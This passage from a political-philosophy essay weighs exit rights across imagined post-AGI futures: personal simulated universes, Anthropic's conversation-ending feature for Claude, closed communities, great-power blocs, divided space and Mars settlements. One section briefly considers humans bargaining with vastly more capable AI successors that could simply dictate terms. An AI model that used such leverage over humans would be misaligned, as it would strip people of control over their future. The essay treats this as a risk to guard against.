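In *Personal Universes*, the computer scientist Yampolskiy (2019) takes the archipelago about as far as it can go by giving each person a whole simulated world. The proposal addresses the difficulty of building an AI that serves everyone when people want incompatible things. A superintelligent AI would run a separate universe for each user and keep adjusting it to what that user wants, instead of merging everyone's values. Users could visit one another. Two users who chose to share a universe would each have to compromise, so Yampolskiy wants them to have a "divorce" option.

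The proposal works well for conflict between users, if someone can keep the underlying computers secure. Nobody has to live under a neighbour's rules or persuade a neighbour to change them. A user may be a king, a slave or a villain, and their universe needn't be fair.

Yampolskiy describes the other inhabitants of each user's universe as philosophical zombies, which behave like conscious beings but experience nothing, or as the computer-controlled characters of a video game. If they are in fact conscious, the proposal gives every user absolute power over a population that can't leave. Eight billion users with a thousand inhabitants in each universe would mean eight trillion inhabitants. Even if only one in a thousand could suffer, there would be eight billion potential victims, about one for every user.

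The divorce option doesn't cover virtual inhabitants. Yampolskiy counts it as an advantage that a catastrophic failure of the AI running a universe would damage only that universe "and its virtual inhabitants". Simpler characters would be less likely to have experiences, but Yampolskiy wants simulations that users can't distinguish from reality, and those users may demand characters who seem fully human.

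The users' own ability to leave is less secure than it looks. Yampolskiy thinks it is probably desirable for them to forget that they are in a simulation, but a user who has forgotten will not ask to leave. Software versions of people could be reset to an earlier state, which would erase any recent decision to leave. A user might also place a copy of her younger self in a separate simulation, and that copy would have as strong a claim to an exit as she does.

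Yampolskiy suggests that users could judge their universe from outside, while watching a recording of their life in it, or after trying other universes. If the system had to wake all users regularly and ask whether they wanted to stay, they would have a real chance to leave. This would not help the king's subjects, who have no life outside their universe.

### Claude's power to end a conversation

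Some AI models already have a very limited form of exit. In August 2025 the AI company Anthropic gave two of its models the ability to end some conversations with users (*Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset*, 2025). In tests before its release, Claude Opus 4 had avoided harmful tasks and shown "apparent distress" when users kept asking for harmful content, and it tended to end such conversations in simulations when it could. Anthropic said it was highly uncertain whether its models had any moral status, but regarded the feature as an easy precaution in case they did.

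Claude may end a conversation only as a last resort, after repeated attempts to redirect it have failed, or when the user asks. Anthropic tells Claude not to end one if someone might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. The user can't send more messages in that conversation but can start another at once, or edit an earlier message and continue from there. The LessWrong post *Anthropic Lets Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 End Conversations* says that Anthropic left these workarounds deliberately.

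Claude's ability to end a conversation is closer to hanging up the phone than to leaving a community. Claude can't move to another company, refuse to run or prevent anyone from copying it. An abusive user loses only one conversation, so the threat of ending it gives them little reason to behave better.

Since 12 November 2026 Anthropic has also banned sustained and needless cruelty towards its models. CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* (2026) reports that the rule applies only in extreme cases. Goa adds that the company enforces it with the same conversation-ending tool and has published no figures on how often Claude uses that tool. A ban on cruelty is still better protection for a mind that can't leave, because it doesn't depend on the mind asking to go.

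### Rules that must hold in every community

To protect those who can't leave, an archipelago would need at least the following rules everywhere, whatever its members had agreed.

| Rule | Whom it protects | What the guarantor must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| No torture, sexual abuse or severe neglect | Everyone, including animals where it applies | Enter homes and farms and remove the victim |
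| Essential medical care | Children and dependent adults | Overrule a parent or guardian |
| Enough schooling to live elsewhere | Children | Check what they have learned |
| No marriage or binding lifelong vow before adulthood | Children | Annul it |
| Regular private contact with an outsider | Children and dependent adults | Send its own visitors |
| No creating or copying minds that may suffer without a licence | Possible digital minds | Inspect large computers |

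These rules require more moral agreement than a bare right to leave, so there is a strong case for keeping the list short. Almost every community would accept a ban on torture, at least in principle. Schooling is more contentious, and the evidence on the Amish favours restraint. Forcing every Amish child to stay in school until 16 might damage a way of life that most of them choose. Ben-Porath's fund for adults who want the education they missed would instead help the minority who leave. That compromise would not be enough for children whose community taught them almost nothing.

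The rule about digital minds would be the hardest to agree on. A community convinced that software can't suffer would see the inspections as an expensive intrusion, and it might be right. The guarantor could begin with precautions that place little burden on owners, such as a ban on pointless cruelty and a limit on copying, and add stricter ones if stronger evidence emerges that some of these minds can suffer.

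## What plural futures without a real way out would look like

It may never be possible to enforce exit rights everywhere, but the world could still contain a great variety of communities, because variety does not depend on people being free to choose between them. If a hundred communities each followed a different religion and never let anyone leave, there would be a hundred ways of life, but each resident would have access to only one. If the borders then opened and everyone moved to the three most comfortable communities, people would be freer but the world would be less varied.

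### Ramsahoye's four outcomes

Ramsahoye treats variety and openness as separate variables in a typology of futures after AGI. Cultural integrity is how well a community passes on its way of life to children and newcomers, and permeability is how easily people and ideas cross its borders.

| | Closed borders | Open borders |
|---|---|---|
| Cultures preserve themselves | Enclosure: many distinct cultures, each sealed off | Uplift: distinct cultures, with people and ideas moving between them |
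| Cultures fail to preserve themselves | Collapse: isolated communities that have lost their traditions and cannot start new ones | Takeover: one culture spreads everywhere |

Ramsahoye hopes for uplift and places today's world somewhere in the middle, though closer to enclosure, since immigration laws restrict movement and people have almost nowhere to start a new society. In collapse, the least familiar of the four, every community is sealed off and stagnant, so none can help the others recover. Ramsahoye contrasts this with a traditional view of European history, in which western Europe stagnated after the fall of Rome and recovered partly because the Byzantine and Islamic worlds had preserved Greek learning and built on it.

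A community's place in the table doesn't show how well it treats people. Ramsahoye accepts that an enclosed world could contain only good societies, with everyone happening to live in the one that suits them. Even then, people whose wishes changed could not move, and communities could not learn from each other's mistakes.

### The symmetry problem

Aaron Aggarwal, who wrote part of Ramsahoye's essay, calls the central difficulty the "symmetry problem". A community that fears takeover can close its borders, filter foreign news and control whom its members meet. These barriers protect its culture, but they also trap its members, suppress dissent and keep out moral ideas that might improve it. If the community removes the barriers, it is exposed to takeover again.

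Ramsahoye gives the example of sati, the burning of Hindu widows, which the British East India Company banned in India. A barrier strong enough to keep the Company out would have spared Indians a foreign conquest but left widows without the protection of that ban.

Communities might all end up closed without anyone planning it. Suppose there are 50 open communities and 50 closed ones, and each decade outside cultures absorb 20 percent of the open ones but only 5 percent of the closed ones. After fifty years, about 16 open communities and 39 closed ones would remain.

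A community could try to restrict what comes in while still letting people leave. Alexander's Christiantopia bans foreign films but has to tolerate an embassy that hands out free tickets out. This helps a good deal, but people who leave may write home about what they found, so nervous elders will still see departures as a threat. And if every community barred newcomers to protect its own culture, people who were free to leave would have nowhere to go.

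Aggarwal thinks a stable middle position exists only if communities can defend themselves selectively, for example by blocking manipulation while letting in honest criticism. It is unclear whether they could do this after AGI. Someone would also have to decide which criticism was honest, and rulers tend to treat criticism of themselves as manipulation.

### Blocs that leave each other alone

A few great powers might agree to stay out of each other's affairs to avoid war. George Orwell expected something like this in *You and the Atom Bomb* (1945). He thought expensive weapons favoured despotism because only a few large states could make them, whereas ordinary people could get hold of a rifle. Two or three "super-states" would each have atomic bombs and tacitly agree never to use them on one another. They could still threaten people who could not retaliate, and he thought subject peoples and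 oppressed classes would have even worse prospects than before.

Exit could disappear from such a world gradually. The blocs first promise not to attack each other. Each then complains that the others' broadcasts are interference, and they all agree to stop them. Refugees become the next source of conflict. If one bloc shelters a well-known dissident, her former rulers have a grievance, which is dangerous between nuclear powers. Even a bloc that treats its own people decently might send her back to keep the peace. Meanwhile, the blocs take control of the small neutral countries where she could have gone.

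Dissidents and conquered minorities would be worst off. The other blocs would probably know from satellites and spies what was happening to these people, but they would have promised not to act on it.

Whether such a world could recover depends on how much the blocs still compete. Bryan Caplan, summarising his work on totalitarianism for Econlib (2005), argues that totalitarian rulers need successors who believe in the system. While freer countries exist, however, rulers must either expose those successors to outside influences or fall behind their rivals. A bloc that no enemy could conquer would escape this dilemma, because it could fall behind without being conquered. A firm promise of non-interference therefore makes war less likely but also removes one of the pressures that have weakened such regimes.

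Rivals can also strengthen a regime. Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Part 6* discusses how the three warring super-states in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* "prop one another up", and argues that totalitarian governments stay in power by making their subjects afraid of vicious foreign enemies. Rivals seem most useful to a regime when its people know a foreign country exists but learn nothing true about life there.

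Orwell feared that this arrangement would be "horribly stable", and saw little that could upset it except slow changes in population. The actual cold war was less bleak because the two sides never sealed themselves off as completely as he expected, and Western countries took in people who escaped from the East. His forecast fits better if future blocs can close their borders more tightly and no longer want each other's refugees.

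### Dividing space for good

The online essay *Stratified Utopia* proposes dividing the universe between two kinds of values. "Mundane" values concern family, parties, sacred places and the like, and people can satisfy them on or near Earth. "Exotic" values, such as creating as much wellbeing as possible, can use any number of distant galaxies. This is a moral trade much like MacAskill and Moorhouse's bargain over the Milky Way, and each side would get nearly everything it wanted.

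Space would then consist of shells around the Earth. The innermost would resemble the present world, but without extreme poverty or factory farming. People in the next shell would live for centuries, those beyond them would have bodies of their own design, and those farther out would live in simulations. The outermost shells might contain nothing recognisably human. When a reader asks whether someone who wanted to live forever would have to leave Earth, the author answers that this seems a plausible bargain.

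Having to leave Earth would be reasonable if people knew they could. But the essay also proposes "firewalls" that keep people in the inner shells from learning about the outer ones, so that ordinary concerns still feel meaningful and nobody from outside can interfere. Suppose Tomas, who lives on Earth, is dying at 30 of a disease that doctors two shells away can cure. He doesn't ask to go because he has never heard of the outer shells. Nobody is holding him on Earth, but his situation doesn't meet the first condition of effective exit.

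The author recognises the injustice and suggests moving people outward when they die, provided they would agree on reflection. Tomas would probably be glad to wake up cured, but somebody else would have decided what he wanted, and his family would still have buried him. Another option is to copy people while they are alive and send the copy, but then the original Tomas would stay behind with the disease.

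Tomas is worst off in a version of this future that works as its author intends. Other shells could be far worse. A commenter on *Sanctuary for Humans*, a short essay that proposes reserving the Earth or the solar system for humans, warns that if everyone gets a share of the universe, 0.1 percent of people can use their share to do something that 95 percent strongly oppose. The commenter's example is torturing copies of a controversial politician. The copies would have no way out, and a firewall could keep the people most likely to object from learning about it.

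A cosmic bargain would divide space between humanity and its AI successors. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* describes a version in which humans accept a limited part of the universe in return for being able to survive and flourish there. They would need some leverage, which might come from still controlling whether to release the AI, or from the AI wanting a reputation for keeping its word. It is hard to see how humans could rely on such a bargain. If they could read an AI's mind well enough to trust its promise, they could probably have built an AI that shared their values, and would then have had less need for a bargain. If the AI were vastly more capable than they were, they might also have to take whatever it offered.

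The worst-off people under a cosmic bargain would be those whose human rulers mistreated them. The neighboring AIs could easily know about the mistreatment and could stop it with little effort, but the bargain might require them to leave human affairs alone. The victims could not move to the AIs' region either, if it had no air or no place for human beings.

Both proposals settle the division once, whereas an exit right lets people keep choosing. The people who negotiate the boundaries might each get the region they want, but their great-grandchildren will be born on one side or the other without having agreed to anything. Distance makes it hard for people to change their minds later. A call for help from a settlement 50 light years away takes 50 years to arrive, and a ship travelling at a tenth of the speed of light then takes 500 years to get there. Anyone who sets out for a better society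 at that distance may find a completely different one when they arrive.

If star systems are also easy to defend, a bad division could last indefinitely. According to Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, owners might later trade some systems or give them away, but the final division would still depend heavily on the first. This supports a suggestion in *How to Make the Future Better* that people might delay widespread space settlement to keep their options open. This is also a reason to write exit rights into the original agreement, by reserving neutral territory that must admit anyone and routes that nobody may close. Later generations could not easily add such terms, because every owner who benefited from closed borders would have to consent.

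### Settlements where somebody controls the air

In *An Essay on Extraterrestrial Liberty*, the astrobiologist Charles Cockell (2008) argues that space settlers will depend on each other so completely, and need so many safety rules, that whoever runs a settlement will have the means to control them. He warns that space could therefore produce "some of the most appalling tyrannies that human society can contrive", even though people often imagine it as a frontier where anyone who dislikes the government can move on.

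In a Martian settlement, one careless person can let the air out and kill everyone, so somebody must have the authority to inspect equipment and forbid dangerous behaviour. In a 2022 piece about his book *Interplanetary Liberty* for The Page 99 Test, Cockell calls central power there inevitable because anarchy would lead to disaster. Cockell (2009), in *Liberty and the Limits to the Extraterrestrial State*, finds the danger of monopoly clearest in oxygen production. A governor who controls the only oxygen plant can threaten anyone's life without guards.

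Such a governor could honestly say that anyone may leave, and this would satisfy the formal standard. The airlock would be unlocked, but anyone who walked through it without a suit would die within minutes. To leave alive, a resident would need a suit, a vehicle, somewhere to go and permission to use the launch pad. The planets are well placed for a flight from Mars to Earth only about once every 26 months, so a resident who quarrels with the governor might have to depend on his air supply for another two years before the next ship.

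Cockell's remedy is for engineers to treat freedom as a design requirement, alongside the hazards and faults they already consider, according to Ground Based Space Matters' *Freedom Engineering* (2021). One example, described in Space Settlement Progress' *Freedom Engineering in Space*, is to have many sources of oxygen instead of one central plant. Suppose five independent plants can each supply 30 percent of what a settlement needs. If one owner cuts off supplies, the other four still provide 120 percent, so that owner can't coerce residents. If two owners collude, only 90 percent is left and people have to ration their air. Competition therefore protects residents only as long as the suppliers stay independent, and it doesn't give anyone the means to leave.

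Children born in the settlement would probably be worst off. They would never have chosen to live there, would have no home elsewhere, and might find Earth's gravity hard to bear after growing up on Mars. Adults who still owed money for their passage would be nearly as stuck. People on Earth would hear about conditions mainly through transmitters the governor controlled. A rescue mission would take months to arrive, and any fighting could break the structures that kept the hostages alive.

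A young settlement would be easier to reform than an old one. While it needed spare parts from Earth, suppliers could demand that it admit inspectors, although an actual embargo would hurt the residents first. The residents would have some power too, because a small settlement can't easily replace its oxygen technicians, and even a short strike would frighten the governor. Both kinds of pressure would weaken as the settlement learned to make its own parts and automated its maintenance. Cockell's later *Essay on the Causes and Consequences of Extraterrestrial Tyranny* adds that the vast distances in space encourage isolation and self-sufficiency.

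Nobody has lived in a permanent settlement beyond Earth, so this is prediction. Cockell may underestimate the settlers, who could refuse to leave Earth without guarantees. But those guarantees would have to hold after the settlers could no longer turn back, when a governor would gain most by breaking them.

### Open borders between identical places

People could also lose their alternatives even if every border stayed open. If a thousand communities all had the same schools, working hours and beliefs, a person could move whenever she liked but would find the same life everywhere. If that life is worth 20 to her, her outside option is worth no more than 20, even if moving is free.

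Communities can become alike without being forced to. Suppose that 10 of 100 equally rich communities adopt very long working hours and grow by 3 percent a year, while the rest grow by 1 percent. After 200 years those 10 would own about 85 percent of all wealth. The others might copy them to keep up, even if most people in every community preferred shorter hours. Ramsahoye describes other ways this could happen, including ideas that spread because they are catchy, a superpower that exports its language and customs, and a vision of utopia that everybody sincerely adopts.

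*Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* says a liberal need not object if people freely converge on one way of life, but should object if competition or catchy ideas effectively force them away from the alternatives. This distinction is useful but hard to apply. In the example of working hours, each community chose freely, but its choice left the others with worse options.

The worst-off people would be those who fit the common culture badly, such as a strict religious family in a world where every school teaches the same secular curriculum, or a man who can't bear the universal working day. Their neighbours could see that they were unhappy and would be free to help, but might mistake the problem for a personal failing because they had no different society to compare with their own.

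This future should be the easiest of the four to reverse, because discontented people can find each other and start a new community if they can get land and are free to make their own rules. That becomes harder if the common culture has been written into law, so that a community with unusual schools is illegal everywhere, and as time passes and fewer people remember how the older ways of life worked.

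### Many closed communities or one ruler

A single global ruler would remove both variety and exit. In the Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government*, the legal scholar Ilya Somin objects to world government mainly because people could not leave it. He grants that a world state might open its internal borders but doubts it would, since many governments restrict movement within their own countries. He also argues that a global tyranny would have no freer rivals, which have been the greatest threat to totalitarian regimes.

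Much of this also applies to a world of sealed communities, where rivals exist but can neither invade nor show residents another way to live. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill imagines Stalin filling the army, the police and the Politburo with copies of his own mind. A ruler who did this, even in one sealed community, would never have to worry about a disloyal successor.

This example uses invented numbers to compare a world under a single ruler with a world of a hundred closed communities of equal size. Any government has a 20 percent chance of being terrible, independently of the others, and life under a terrible one is worth minus 50. Life under a good global ruler is worth 90, because that ruler can prevent wars and pay for things that benefit everyone. Life in a good closed community is worth 80. A terrible government has a 25 percent chance of eventually falling,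 or 60 percent if its people can learn about better places.

| Measure | One ruler | A hundred closed communities |
|---|---|---|
| Average value of a life | 62 | 54 |
| Chance that everyone starts under a terrible government | 20% | Almost zero |
| Chance that somebody does | 20% | Almost 100% |
| Chance that a terrible government falls, if no news crosses borders | 25% | 25% |
| Chance that it falls, if news does cross borders | 25%, as there is nowhere better to hear about | 60% |

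Someone who cares only about the average should prefer the single ruler, while someone who most fears a disaster for all of humanity should prefer the closed communities, because many of them will almost certainly be good. But about twenty of them will almost certainly be terrible, whereas a single ruler offers an 80 percent chance that nobody lives under a terrible government. Concern for the worst case can therefore support either world, depending on whether it means a disaster for all of humanity or the worst life that anyone has to live.

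If neither people nor news can pass between communities, the chance of recovery is the same in both worlds, because eighty good communities can't help people who never hear of them. On average, fifteen communities would stay terrible permanently. If news gets through, that average falls to eight, because residents who still can't leave can learn that people elsewhere live better and demand the same at home.

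The example favours the closed communities by assuming that their governments fail independently. If they all bought the same surveillance system or copied the same successful tyrant, many could fail together. The example may also favour the single ruler, since a government with no rivals has less reason to keep life at 90.

Over long periods, the chance of recovery matters more than how many governments start out well. Somin worries about a world government with a 1 percent chance of becoming a dictatorship each year. Over a century, the chance is about 63 percent (Somin gives 37 percent, which is the chance of avoiding it). A closed community with the same yearly risk is in the same danger. If a dictatorship then has a 4 percent chance each year of becoming free again, people will live under one about a fifth of the time in the long run. If that chance is only 0.1 percent, they will live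 under one for about ten years in every eleven, even if every government was good at the start.
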